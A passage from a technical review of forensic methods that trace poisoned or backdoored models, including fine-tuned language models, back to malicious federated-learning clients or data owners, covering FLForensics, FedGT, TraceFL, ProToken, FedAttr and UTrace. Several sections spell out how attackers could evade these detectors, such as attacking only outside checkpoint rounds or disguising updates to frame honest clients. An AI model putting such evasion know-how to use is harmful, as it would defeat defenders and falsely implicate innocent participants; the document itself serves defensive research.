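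If the server logged a filter's decisions, the log could help an investigator. FLTrust and FLAME assess whole updates, so the log would show which clients' updates they rejected or down-weighted, and when. Median and Trim work on one parameter at a time, so a log could show at most how often they left out each client's values. Either kind of log is weak evidence. In Zhang and colleagues' backdoor tests, FLAME rejected 29% of honest updates and only 48% of malicious ones.

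### Replaying a detector on stored updates

The experiments above tested FLDetector and FLTracer only during training. An investigator could also run them afterward on a training record, but the record would have to contain more information than such records typically do.

FLDetector needs runs of consecutive rounds because it predicts each update from the one before, but Jia and colleagues saved only every tenth round. An investigator could try to predict across the gap, but the formula relies on updates changing at a constant rate as the model moves, an approximation that gets worse the further the model moves. With the same storage, the server could save 15 runs of ten consecutive rounds instead of 150 isolated rounds, though it might miss an attack between runs. If only some clients take part in each round, the same client may not appear in two consecutive rounds.

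FLTracer needs the complete updates from every client in a round because it ranks their values against each other. It also needs at least three rounds to fit its model of each client, preferably from before the attack. Storing only a compressed version of the updates could destroy the small differences it relies on.

The investigator would also need a way to combine results from many rounds. FLTracer's false positive rate applies to a single round. Wrongly excluding a client does little harm during training, because the client can return in the next round, but in an investigation the errors accumulate. In Zhang and colleagues' setup, ten of 100 clients take part in each round, so a client takes part about 20 times in 200 rounds. At the average false positive rate of 2.67%, 42% of honest clients would be flagged at least once if errors were independent. Accusing only clients that FLTracer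 flags in most of their rounds would avoid this, unless the same few honest clients are wrongly flagged repeatedly, which is quite likely with non-IID data.

Rerunning a detector that was already used during training would achieve little. The poisoned model reached deployment because the detector missed the attack, and it will usually give the same results on the same updates. A different detector might do better, but its published accuracy includes many attacks that the original would have stopped, and the attacks that got through are generally harder to detect.

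### Naming clients when the server sees only sums

Under secure aggregation, the server can't examine individual updates. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) works around this with group testing, which is also used in medical screening. If few people are infected, a laboratory can pool samples from many people, and a single negative result clears everyone in the pool.

In FedGT, the server puts the clients into overlapping groups and sees the sum of each group's models. With five clients, for example, one group could contain clients 1, 2 and 4 and the other clients 2, 3 and 5. If only the first group's sum looks poisoned, the second group's clean result clears clients 2, 3 and 5, so the culprit is client 1, client 4 or both. If both sums look poisoned, the simplest explanation is client 2, because it is in both groups, but clients 1 and 3 acting together would produce the same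 result. More groups make it easier to tell such explanations apart.

The main experiments used 15 clients in eight overlapping groups of four. The server tested each group's model on 100 labeled examples and treated the best-performing cluster of groups as clean and the rest as poisoned. It calculated how likely each client was to be malicious given all eight results, assuming each result had a 5% chance of being wrong. The actual error rates for targeted attacks were about 5% on MNIST, 9% on CIFAR-10 and 20% on ISIC2019, a collection of skin-lesion photographs with data that was strongly non-IID across clients.

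On CIFAR-10, five malicious clients labeled horses as deer. Without a defence, the finished model made this mistake for 38.4% of horses. The stricter version of FedGT reduced that to 5.3%, close to the 3.7% that the model would have reached if the server had known who the attackers were. But FedGT also removed honest clients, so overall accuracy was four percentage points lower than it would have been with that knowledge.

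The skin-lesion results were worse for honest clients. With five malicious clients, balanced accuracy (the average across the different diagnoses) was 54.9%, compared with 60.3% when the server did nothing and 61.0% when it removed exactly the right clients. Xhemrishi and colleagues acknowledge that FedGT flags some honest clients because their data is very unusual. They argue that removing such clients can improve the model, as it did in some of their tests. That may justify leaving a client out of training, but not accusing it of an attack.

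FedGT also fails if every group contains a malicious client, because it then flags every client as malicious. With eight groups, the chance of this is at most 20% as long as no more than five of the 15 clients are malicious. The test can detect only damage that shows up on ordinary labeled examples, such as confusing horses with deer. It misses a backdoor that needs a trigger, unless the server's examples happen to contain that trigger.

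Clients lose some privacy, because the server can isolate the combined model of as few as four clients instead of seeing only the total for all 15. The server also has to create the groups during training, because nobody can work out the group sums later from the overall total. Xhemrishi and colleagues ran the test once, in the first or fifth round. An investigator could ask the clients to repeat a round in groups after a failure, but a malicious client would know why and could send a clean update.

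## Scoring a client's influence on one misclassified input

To score a client's influence, the investigator takes the misclassified input x and the wrong label y, and estimates how far that client's updates moved the model towards predicting y for x, whether or not the updates look unusual.

Researchers measured client influence before anyone used it for forensics. *Toward Understanding the Influence of Individual Clients in Federated Learning* (2020) defines it as the effect of removing the client. Retraining without each client takes a lot of computation, so one shortcut is to estimate the effect from the Hessian, a table of how each parameter's gradient changes when any parameter changes. *Towards Interpretable Federated Learning* (2023) estimates that this takes on the order of p³n operations for p parameters and n training examples. The network that Jia and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10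 has only about 270,000 parameters, but its Hessian would have about 73 billion entries. Their method, FLForensics (NeurIPS 2025), needs only gradients.

### Deriving the score

FLForensics measures the misclassification with the cross-entropy loss, L(x, y; w), which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that model w gives to label y for input x. A backdoor that raises the target label's probability from 1% to 90% lowers the loss from 4.6 to 0.1. FLForensics aims to divide that drop among the clients.

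In round t the parameters move from w(t) to w(t+1). For a small move, a first-order expansion gives the new loss:

L(x, y; w(t+1)) ≈ L(x, y; w(t)) + ∇L(x, y; w(t)) · (w(t+1) − w(t))

The gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter rises. The dot means multiplying each entry by the change in that parameter and adding up the results. Summing over all R rounds cancels the intermediate losses:

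L(x, y; start) − L(x, y; end) ≈ −Σ ∇L(x, y; w(t)) · (w(t+1) − w(t))

The left side is the total fall in loss. To get one client's part in it, Jia and colleagues pretend that client i's update alone moved the model, so they replace w(t+1) − w(t) with a(t)·gᵢ(t). They then keep only the checkpoints in which the client took part:

sᵢ = −Σ a(t) · ∇L(x, y; w(t)) · gᵢ(t)

A positive score means the client's updates tended to make the wrong answer more likely. The server computes one gradient per checkpoint and uses it for every client.

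This score is calculated as if each client's update were applied in full. Under a plain average of n updates, a client's real contribution is 1/n of its score, but this factor is the same for every client, so it doesn't affect how they compare. The assumption is harder to defend under a robust aggregation rule. If FLAME rejects an update, that update has no effect on the model, but the client still gets a score for it.

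In their experiments, Jia and colleagues also rescale every update to length 1 before computing the score, so that a few large updates don't dominate. This probably explains why the scaling attack's multiplier made no difference to FLForensics, which identified every client correctly for multipliers from 0.5 to 40. After rescaling, however, the scores no longer approximate shares of the fall in loss. They measure how consistently a client pushed towards the misclassification, regardless of the updates' size, so a client that sent tiny updates in the wrong direction can score as high as one that sent large ones.

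### Why honest clients score high, and the second score

An honest client with many examples of label y also gets a high score, because its updates make y more likely for almost any input, including x. Jia and colleagues tested a variant, FLForensics-A, that uses only the score above and accuses every cluster of clients whose average score is positive. Against the scaling attack on CIFAR-10, it accused all 20 malicious clients and 10 of the 80 honest ones. Those ten were probably the group for the target label, since the 100 clients were divided into ten groups, one for each class. The results on fruit photographs fit the same pattern, as the 40 clients were in groups of four and the variant accused four honest clients.

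FLForensics therefore computes a second score, s', in the same way but with a non-target input x' in place of x and the same label y. For a label-rich honest client, both scores should be high. A malicious client's updates make y more likely mainly when the trigger is present, so its s' should be low. Other honest clients should score low on both.

The non-target input can be a real example of class y or random noise. Jia and colleagues use noise by default because the server may have no real data. Using a real example gave the same accuracy in 12 of their 15 tests and changed it by at most two percentage points in the other three.

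### From scores to accusations

The server turns the pairs of scores into accusations as follows:

1. It treats each client as a point (s, s') and divides each axis by the range of the scores on it.
2. It groups the points with HDBSCAN, a clustering method that looks for dense regions, works out the number of clusters itself and leaves isolated points as outliers. In these experiments a cluster needed at least seven members.
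3. It keeps the clusters whose average s is positive as suspects.
4. For each suspect cluster it divides the total s' by the total s. It calculates the same ratio for all the suspect clusters together and uses that as the threshold.
5. It accuses every suspect cluster whose ratio is no higher than the threshold, and every outlier whose own ratio is no higher.

The published procedure does not check that an outlier's s is positive. An outlier with s = −0.1 and s' = 0.5 has a ratio of −5, so the server would accuse it even though its updates pushed against the misclassification. Ignoring outliers with a negative s would fix this.

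This example has two parameters, one checkpoint and a = 1. The loss gradient is (−1, −0.2) for the target input x and (−0.2, −1) for the non-target input x'. Raising the first parameter therefore makes y more likely mainly for x, and raising the second does so mainly for x'. Client A is malicious, B is honest and label-rich, and C is honest but has few examples of y. Each client is its own cluster.

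| Client | Update | s | s' | Ratio s'/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| B | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.21 |
| C | (−0.6, −0.8) | −0.76 | −0.92 | Not a suspect |

For B, s is 1 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.76. The threshold is (0.20 + 0.92) / (1.00 + 0.76) = 0.64. A's ratio is below it and B's is above it, so the server accuses A and clears B.

### A method that always accuses someone

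Without A, the example has no malicious client. B is the only suspect left, so the threshold equals B's own ratio of 1.21, and the server accuses B.

Once any cluster has a positive average score, the server always accuses at least one. This is because the threshold is an average of the suspect clusters' ratios, weighted by their total s, and the lowest ratio can't be higher than the average. An investigator who expelled the guilty clients and then reran the method on the rest to check for accomplices would probably accuse an innocent group.

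This happened in two tests by Jia and colleagues, each with 100 clients. The backdoor never worked when the trigger was a black shape, and it worked on 0.1% of target inputs when the trigger was a white square of two by two pixels. In both cases, FLForensics accused ten honest clients and none of the 20 malicious ones. Few people would investigate a backdoor that never works, but someone who investigates an ordinary mistake is in a similar position.

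Jia and colleagues propose running a check first. If every suspect cluster has a ratio between 0.2 and 5, then x and x' look alike, and the server treats the failure as an ordinary mistake and accuses nobody. This check correctly sorted 96% of target inputs and 98% of other misclassified inputs. It clears B when A is gone, because B's ratio of 1.21 is well inside the range. But it also clears A when A is present, because A's ratio of 0.20 is exactly on the boundary, which counts as inside. Jia and colleagues report results only for this range, and a range that is safe for one dataset may not suit another.

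The check also can't distinguish a malicious client from an honest one with unusual data. Suppose a hospital holds many correctly labeled photographs that happen to resemble x. Its updates would raise the probability of y for x but not for noise, giving it a low ratio like a malicious client's.

### What the theorems assume

Jia and colleagues prove that malicious clients have an s at least as high as that of honest clients who aren't label-rich, and that the gap s' − s is no larger for malicious clients than for honest ones. A separate theorem covers label-rich honest clients, on the assumption that their updates lower the loss on x at least as much as other honest clients' do. The main results rest on four premises:

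- The loss is locally linear, so the first-order formula is exact for a whole client update.
- Every client takes part in every checkpoint round.
- The non-target input is a real example of class y, whereas most of the experiments used noise.
- At every checkpoint, applying any malicious client's update to the global model would leave the loss on x no higher than applying any honest client's update would, and the loss on x' no lower.

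The last premise is their formal definition of a poisoning attack, and the proofs depend mainly on it. If the loss is linear, an update lowers it by the client's score for that round, apart from the learning rate. The definition therefore already implies that malicious clients have the higher s and the lower s' in each round. The proofs sum these inequalities over the checkpoints.

Real attackers may not fit the definition. A malicious client that behaves honestly in some rounds does not meet it. A malicious hospital with many genuine examples of y doesn't either, because its update may lower the loss on x' more than the update of an honest hospital that has none. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may not hold in practice.

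The theorems also apply to a slightly different method from the one in the experiments, because they cover updates at their original length rather than rescaled to length 1. Suppose a malicious update of length 3 lowers the loss on x by 0.9 and an honest update of length 0.5 lowers it by 0.5. After rescaling, the malicious client scores 0.3 and the honest one scores 1.0.

The last step also has a gap. The server compares ratios, not the difference between the scores, and the proof that malicious clients have lower ratios works only if their s' is zero or more. For example, a malicious client with scores (2, −0.2) and an honest one with scores (1, −0.15) satisfy the theorems, but their ratios are −0.10 and −0.15, and the threshold is −0.12. The server would accuse the honest client and clear the malicious one. This can happen only when both clients have a negative s', so it may be rare, but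 the proof doesn't rule it out.

### Results on five datasets

The evidence for FLForensics is therefore mainly experimental. Jia and colleagues ran the three attacks they used against FLDetector on the same five datasets, again with a fifth of the clients malicious. The server averaged the updates, and each investigation started from one misclassified target input picked at random. For the tweets, which the model classified as positive or negative, the trigger was the phrase "debug FLpoisoning".

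FLForensics classified every client correctly in 11 of the 15 tests. Across all 15, it accused 267 clients, six of whom were honest, and missed three of the 264 malicious clients. About 2% of the clients it accused were innocent, compared with one in three for Poison Forensics in the earlier example.

The table gives each method's worst detection accuracy across the three attacks. FLForensics-G is a combination that Jia and colleagues built from GAS, an existing method that scores individual training examples. They gave both FLForensics-G and Poison Forensics access to the clients' training data, which a federated server normally doesn't have.

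| Dataset | FLForensics | FLForensics-A (s only) | FLForensics-G | Poison Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| MNIST | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Sentiment140 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| ImageNet-Fruits | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

A method that accused nobody would get 0.80 throughout. The first two columns differ largely because the second score cleared the honest clients that FLForensics-A accused.

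All of these attacks planted wrongly labeled examples or trained on them. Jia and colleagues also tried an attack that leaves the labels correct. Malicious clients altered pictures of cats so that the network represented them like dogs. FLForensics identified all 20 malicious clients but also flagged five honest ones.

The method does not need most clients to look alike, which is an advantage over detectors that measure distance from the median. When 40% of the clients were malicious, it still flagged no honest clients and missed 5% of the malicious ones. It missed 15% of them when the data was divided most unevenly. Nobody has shown what happens when malicious clients are the majority.

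FLForensics also worked after robust aggregation rules had failed to stop the attack. With Trim, Median or FLTrust, its accuracy was at least 0.98 against all three attacks. Results were slightly worse with FLAME, where it flagged three honest clients as malicious after the scaling attack and eight after the edge attack. Jia and colleagues attribute the scaling-attack errors to FLAME having weakened the backdoor, which left the malicious clients less distinct from the label-rich ones.

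For CIFAR-10, saving 50 checkpoints instead of the default 150 reduced storage from 15.22 gigabytes to about five, and the method still classified every client correctly. With only ten checkpoints, or about one gigabyte, it still identified every malicious client but also misclassified three honest ones as malicious.

The storage saving disappears if each round includes only some of the clients. Jia and colleagues found no errors when the server selected between 10% and 60% of clients per round, but for that test they saved every round, which at 60% would take roughly 90 gigabytes. Saving fewer rounds would leave some clients with more saved updates than others. Those clients would tend to have larger scores for that reason alone, because s is a sum and not an average.

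### Weak, intermittent and evasive attacks

An attacker might try to reduce its score by poisoning less often. Jia and colleagues had each malicious client attack in each round with a fixed probability and behave honestly otherwise:

| Probability of attacking in a round | Attack success rate | Malicious clients missed | Honest clients accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 68.2% | 0% | 0% |
| 80% | 61.2% | 5% | 0% |
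| 50% | 54.5% | 10% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 35% | 1.3% |

They conclude that an attacker faces a dilemma, because an attack that is hard to trace is also ineffective. The trend supports this, but the backdoor in the last row still works one time in five, which is useful to anyone who can try repeatedly, and seven of the 20 malicious clients would remain in the group. Putting the trigger in a random place in each image had a similar effect, with a 10.2% success rate and 30% of the malicious clients missed.

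In another test, all the malicious clients attacked together at regular intervals. When they attacked every second or every fifth round, the backdoor stayed as strong as before, at about 73%, and FLForensics identified every malicious client. But the server saved a checkpoint every tenth round, so if it and the attackers counted from the same round, every checkpoint fell in a round with an attack. An attacker who knew the schedule could attack in every round except the checkpoint rounds. The record would then contain only the malicious clients' honest updates, and the label-rich clients would be the most likely suspects. Choosing the checkpoints at random and keeping them secret would prevent attackers from avoiding them deliberately.

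None of the tests included an attacker who tries to raise s'. A malicious client could do this by adding noise images labeled y to its training data, so that it resembles a label-rich client. In the example above, suppose A sends (0.5, 0.87) instead of (1, 0). Its s falls from 1.00 to 0.67 and its s' rises to 0.97, for a ratio of 1.44. The threshold becomes 1.32, and the server accuses B, whose ratio is still 1.21. The preliminary check would prevent this accusation by classifying the failure as an ordinary mistake, but A would remain undetected. The disguise reduces A's push towards the misclassification by a third in each round, though A might be able to make up the difference over many rounds.

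Untargeted attacks also defeat the method. They cause errors on ordinary inputs, so the misclassified input x is the same kind of input as x'. There is then no reason to expect a malicious client's score to be high on one and low on the other, so the ratio cannot be used to identify the client.

### Tracing a prediction through the neurons

FLForensics tracks the loss throughout training, while *TraceFL* (Gill, Anwar and Gulzar, 2025) breaks down a single prediction by the finished model, using the client models from one round.

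Their method relies on the fact that plain averaging combines the clients' models weight by weight. Suppose a neuron has one input with the value 10, and two clients of equal size have given its weight the values 0.2 and 0.6. The global weight is 0.4 and the neuron's output, before any further processing, is 4. Of this, 1 comes from the first client and 3 from the second. TraceFL applies the same division throughout the network:

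1. It runs the input through the global model and records what each neuron receives and produces.
2. It computes the gradient of the prediction with respect to each neuron's output, to find the neurons that matter for this prediction.
3. It splits each neuron's output into the clients' shares, and multiplies each share by the neuron's gradient.
4. It adds up each client's results, giving more weight to later layers, and converts the totals into scores that sum to one. The client with the highest score is the one it holds responsible.

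The split in step 3 requires a weighted average, so it doesn't carry over directly to rules such as Median.

TraceFL identified the right client for about 99% of correct predictions, across image and text classifiers. But Gill and colleagues count an answer as right if the named client holds data with the predicted label. Naming an honest client with many examples of that label therefore counts as correct, whereas FLForensics computes its second score to avoid accusing such a client.

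TraceFL's test on wrong predictions is closer to an investigation. One of the ten clients had mislabelled data, such as colon tissue images with "cancer-associated stroma" relabelled as "adipose". TraceFL identified that client in every image setting and in 94% to 97.3% of cases on one of the two text datasets, averaging 99.3% overall. FedDebug, an earlier method by the same researchers that looks for clients whose models' neurons respond unusually, averaged 32% on the images. TraceFL took 3.7 seconds on average, compared with FedDebug's 1.1. TraceFL's accuracy stayed above 99% with up to 1,000 clients, although only ten took part in each round.

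TraceFL was tested under easier conditions than FLForensics. There was exactly one faulty client, the fault was wrong labels rather than a hidden trigger, and TraceFL only had to rank that client first. Its ranking, like any other, puts some client first even when all the clients are honest.

TraceFL's reliance on one round is also a weakness. All the clients begin a round from the same global model, so a backdoor from an earlier round is in every client's copy and can't be used to tell the clients apart. A client that planted its backdoor early and behaved well in the examined round could escape detection. If the clients' datasets differ in size, clients with larger datasets are also credited with more of the starting model's contribution. An investigator could reduce the problem of early backdoors by running TraceFL on several saved rounds, but this would require keeping a record much like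 the one FLForensics needs.

### Tests on language models

TraceFL works only for classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list. *ProToken* (Gill, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) extends it to language models, which generate a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, ProToken measures how much each client's version of certain late layers would support that choice. It uses the gradient to discount parts of those layers that don't affect the token, then adds up the results over the whole response.

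The tests used four models of 270 million to one billion parameters, in four subject areas. Two of the six clients trained on a trigger phrase paired with a fixed refusal to answer. When the finished model produced that refusal, the client ProToken ranked highest was one of those two in 98.62% of cases on average. With 55 clients, 25 of them malicious, the figures were 92% and 95.24% for the two models tested.

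Naming any one malicious client counted as success, so guessing would be right a third of the time with six clients and about 45% of the time with 55. When Gill and colleagues scored layers one at a time, accuracy was 66.34% with gradient weighting and 35.71% without it, which is barely better than guessing. They report that the malicious clients' probabilities were clearly separate from those of honest clients, which were near zero. Part of that separation comes from the final conversion into probabilities, which exaggerates differences. For example, two clients with totals of 50 and 45 would get about 99.3% and 0.7%.

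In the one test of FLForensics on a language model, Zhang and colleagues, who proposed FedAttr, looked for clients that had trained on watermarked documents in breach of a licence, not for attackers. Ten clients fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B for five rounds, three of them using the documents. All ten used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Each update had 24.1 million parameters, so all 50 updates would fit in about five gigabytes, far less than full-model updates would need.

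The released version of FLForensics flagged no clients because HDBSCAN found no clusters among so few of them, so Zhang and colleagues replaced HDBSCAN with k-means. When the watermark was a set of invented facts and the investigators asked about those facts, the k-means version found all three clients in every run, but it also flagged 19% of the others in the setting with complete figures. When the watermark was a subtle preference for certain words, it found between 33% and 56% of the clients and flagged 24% of the others. In the second case, the input was ordinary text with no special connection to the watermark, so this was hardly a fair test of a method that starts from a target input.

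FedAttr found all three clients and accused no others in these tests, and it works under secure aggregation. In each round, the server requests the sums of random groups of clients, some including a given client and some not. The average difference between the two kinds of sum estimates that client's update. After training, the holder of the watermark key adds the estimate to the global model from the start of that round and measures how much the watermark signal increases. When Zhang and colleagues scored the clients' updated models directly, without subtracting the global model's own signal, they accused between 57% and 71% of the innocent clients, because the shared model had already learned the watermark from earlier rounds.

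An investigator might adapt FedAttr to poisoning by measuring the loss on a target input instead of the watermark. But FedAttr assumes that clients follow the protocol, and Zhang and colleagues did not test it against clients that try to evade it.

Other recent work on federated language models tries to stop attacks during training. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) identifies malicious clients from their LoRA updates, and *FedGraph* (2026) looks for clients whose updates are too similar, on the grounds that attackers share a goal while honest clients have varied data. Neither starts from a failure in the finished model. No published work appears to test FLForensics against an actual backdoor in a federated language model.

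## Scoring data owners whose data stay encrypted

Under secure multi-party computation, data owners send no updates, so an investigator can't score updates as FLForensics does. The servers handle only secret shares, and they train on small batches that usually mix several owners' examples. But because the protocol processes every training example, the servers can score each example and then combine the scores by owner. Rose and colleagues' UTrace does this, building on techniques developed for unencrypted training.

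### Scoring one training example

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, consider how a single training step on an example z changes the loss on another example. Let q be the misclassified input paired with its wrong label. The step moves the parameters w against the gradient of the loss on z, with learning rate a. The loss on q then falls by about a · ∇L(z; w) · ∇L(q; w), by the same first-order expansion that FLForensics uses. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on z also moves the model toward the wrong label in q.

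Adding up these falls over every step that used z would require a saved model for every step. The practical version, TracInCP, uses a few checkpoints and treats each one as if the model were about to train on z:

TracInCP(z, q) = Σ a(t) · ∇L(z; w(t)) · ∇L(q; w(t))

*Simfluence* (2023) describes two approximations in this formula. It assumes the loss is roughly linear around each checkpoint, and it replaces the real training steps with a hypothetical step on z. Pruthi and colleagues tested the first on a small network that reads handwritten digits, where the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.978. The second is riskier, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate. When Pruthi and colleagues used the method to find mislabelled CIFAR-10 images, an early checkpoint worked better for deer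 and frogs and a later one worked better for trucks, probably because the model learns different classes at different times.

TracInCP gives identical examples identical scores, as *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out. This helps with duplicated poison, such as the green-dot photographs that hospitals C and D both held. At a given checkpoint, C's copies score the same whether or not D has copies.

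### Replacing inner products with cosine similarity

TracInCP can underrate backdoored examples because an example's gradient shrinks as the model becomes confident in its label. If the model gives the label a probability of 50%, its error on that label is 0.5, but at 99.9% the error is 0.001 and the final-layer gradient is about 500 times smaller. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, call this the low-loss penalty, because it makes well-learned examples look unimportant. Backdoored examples are often well learned, and in one of Rose and colleagues' tests they had much lower loss than typical examples.

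Hammoudeh and Lowd demonstrated the problem by training a network to separate frogs from airplanes, with 150 handwritten zeros added to the airplane class. The zeros should largely determine how the network classifies other zeros, but existing methods consistently failed to rank them as influential. Dividing out the size of the gradients improved the rankings by a factor of up to 25 on a standard measure. The resulting score is called gradient aggregated similarity (GAS):

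GAS(z, q) = Σ a(t) · cos(∇L(z; w(t)), ∇L(q; w(t)))

The cosine is the inner product divided by the lengths of both gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) mentions the opposite problem, that a few unusual examples with very large gradients get exaggerated scores, and dividing by the lengths fixes this too. The drawback, as when FLForensics rescales updates, is that the scores no longer reflect how far each example moved the model.

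UTrace normally uses only the gradients of the final layer or two, which makes the score easier to interpret. The gradient of the final layer's weights is the model's error multiplied by the features, the numbers that represent the image just before classification. The cosine between two of these gradients is therefore the product of the cosine between the errors and the cosine between the features. With only two classes, the cosine between the errors is 1 if the labels match and −1 if they don't.

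Suppose q is a photograph of a suspicious lesion with a blue dot, with the wrong label "harmless". A poisoned photograph from hospital B with the same label scores 0.9 if its features have a cosine similarity of 0.9 with those of q. An ordinary photograph of a harmless mole might score 0.2, because its label matches but its features are less similar. A correctly labeled photograph of a suspicious lesion gets a negative score, however much the lesion looks like the one in q.

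### From examples to owners

Scoring an owner by the average score of its examples hides a small amount of poison. Suppose hospital B has 5,000 photographs, of which five are poisoned and score 0.9, while the rest average zero. (The learning rates here are weights that add up to one, so scores stay between −1 and 1.) B's average is 5 × 0.9 / 5,000 = 0.0009. If the scores of honest photographs have a standard deviation of 0.07, honest owners' averages vary by about 0.001 by chance, so B would not stand out.

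UTrace averages only the k highest scores for each owner. With k = 32, B's score includes the five poisoned photographs and the 27 with the next-highest scores. If the poisoned photographs score 0.9 each and the other 27 score 0.2 each, B gets (5 × 0.9 + 27 × 0.2) / 32 = 0.31. An honest hospital whose top 32 photographs all score 0.2 gets 0.20.

Rose and colleagues also considered adding up an owner's gradients before comparing the total with the gradient for q. This would most closely resemble scoring a federated client's update, but they did not pursue it because it offers no obvious way to pick out the most suspicious examples.

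The best k depends on the attack, which the investigator doesn't know in advance. Rose and colleagues used k = 32 for the image and text datasets and k = 128 for malware. On CIFAR-10, results got worse when k was below 16. With the BadNets backdoor spread over four owners, the share of malicious owners accused fell from nearly 100% at k = 32 to under 40% at k = 64. With an attack on a group of similar images, also spread over four owners, that share was highest at k = 256.

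Rose and colleagues explain that a large k lets honest examples outweigh the poisoned ones. That can't be the whole explanation for BadNets, because each of the four owners had about 625 poisoned images, far more than 64. Many of those images may have scored little higher than clean ones.

The score also tends to be higher for owners with more data, because more of their examples resemble q by chance. If honest scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.07, the top 32 of 5,000 examples average about 0.20, while the top 32 of 50,000 average about 0.24. UTrace does not correct for this, so a large honest hospital is at a disadvantage.

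### What the servers store

UTrace needs a gradient for every training example at every checkpoint. For CIFAR-10, Rose and colleagues used 50 checkpoints and ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million parameters. With 50,000 training images, this requires 2.5 million gradients, which take up about 110 terabytes at four bytes per number.

Keeping only the final layer reduces each gradient to about 5,100 numbers and the total to about 51 gigabytes. It also saves computation, because the servers don't have to compute gradients for the earlier layers. Rose and colleagues found that using only the final layer generally made UTrace just slightly less effective.

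A random projection then compresses each gradient to 64 numbers, bringing the total to 0.64 gigabytes. Each number is a randomly weighted sum of the gradient's original entries. The servers use the same random weights for every example at a checkpoint, so that inner products between compressed gradients equal, on average, those between the original gradients. The 50 saved models take another 2.2 gigabytes. These sizes don't include the effect of secret sharing, which gives every server its own set of shares.

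After compression to 64 numbers, the estimated cosine between two unrelated gradients is typically off by about 0.125, slightly more than the gap between hospital B and an honest hospital in the example. UTrace therefore draws new random weights at every checkpoint, so errors from different checkpoints partly cancel. With the learning rates used for CIFAR-10, this would reduce the typical error for one example to about 0.03.

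### What the servers compute

An investigation begins when a user reports a misclassified input. The servers then carry out these steps on secret shares:

1. They run the input through every saved model, compute the final-layer gradient for the wrong label and compress it with that checkpoint's random weights.
2. They compute the inner product of this gradient with each stored gradient, multiply it by the learning rate and add up the results over the checkpoints.
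3. For each owner, they sort the examples by this total and keep the top 512.
4. They compute the cosine scores of those 512 examples.
5. They average the 32 highest to get the owner's score, and rank the owners.

The third step saves time. Servers can add secret-shared numbers without communicating, but multiplying them requires an exchange of messages, and divisions and square roots require many exchanges. With the shortlist, the servers need these slow operations for only 512 examples per owner. They also save time by combining the two square roots and the division in each cosine into a single operation.

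They sort a table in which every row already contains the numbers needed for the fourth step, and they perform the same operations whatever the data. If they looked up the shortlisted examples directly, the positions they accessed would reveal which examples had scored highest. They output scores only for owners, because scores for individual examples could help someone work out whether a particular patient's record was in the training data.

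The shortlist partly undoes the benefit of using cosines. It ranks examples by inner product, so poison that the model has learned well can miss the top 512 and never get a cosine score. Rose and colleagues found that the shortlist left out the relevant poison for film reviews, so they computed cosine scores for every review.

### Costs

Rose and colleagues measured the running time under two security models. In the weaker one, compromised servers may try to read the data but still follow the protocol. In the stronger one, they may also depart from it. The table gives the times for CIFAR-10. The slow network had a round-trip delay of 80 milliseconds, compared with 0.5 for the local network.

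| | Servers follow the protocol | Servers may cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the record, local network | 374 hours | 1,372 hours |
| One investigation, local network | 44–48 seconds | 187–217 seconds |
| One investigation, slow network | 105–106 minutes | 370–374 minutes |

The first row amounts to 16 days under the weaker model and 57 under the stronger one, for a dataset of thumbnail-sized photographs. The group must spend this time even if no one attacks, but every later investigation can use the same record. Camel, a rival method based on approximate unlearning, took about twice as long to prepare but was faster in each investigation.

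Running the input through the 50 saved models takes most of the time in an investigation. Under the stronger security model on the local network, this took 137 seconds, compared with 2.25 seconds for an ordinary prediction by the finished model. Saving fewer checkpoints would shorten both stages but give the investigator fewer chances to examine the model while it was learning the attack.

### Accuracy with ten owners

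Rose and colleagues tested UTrace on CIFAR-10 with ten owners who had almost identical mixes of classes. They varied the number of malicious owners from one to four, dividing the same total amount of poison among them. Besides BadNets and Witches' Brew, they used a subpopulation attack, which mislabels training images similar to a chosen group of test images, and Sleeper Agent, which plants a backdoor by slightly altering correctly labeled images.

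The table gives the share of malicious owners accused, with a threshold intended to limit false accusations to 0.1%:

| Attack | Poisoned images | One malicious owner | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2,500 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 95.5% |
| Subpopulation | 1,000 | 72.2% | 63.5% | 47.1% | 24.0% |
| Witches' Brew | 500 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 1.4% | 0% |
| Sleeper Agent | 500 | 35.3% | 26.1% | 16.0% | 0.2% |

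UTrace flagged almost no honest owners, with a false positive rate of at most 0.02% for BadNets and 0.1% for the other attacks. But it missed most of the malicious owners when several of them shared one of the subtler attacks. The Witches' Brew percentages are all consistent with 24 trials, so the 50% probably represents 12 owners.

The rankings were much better. For BadNets and Witches' Brew, a malicious owner ranked first in every trial, regardless of how many malicious owners there were. The mean reciprocal rank was between 0.98 and 0.99 for the subpopulation attack and between 0.89 and 0.92 for Sleeper Agent. Sleeper Agent was the only one of the four attacks for which an unlearning-based method ranked owners better throughout.

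UTrace also worked on text. One attack on a film-review classifier used sentences rewritten in the style of the Bible as the trigger. UTrace identified every malicious owner when there were one or two, and 85% when there were four. When the trigger was a pair of random letters, the rate was 83% with one malicious owner and 34% with four.

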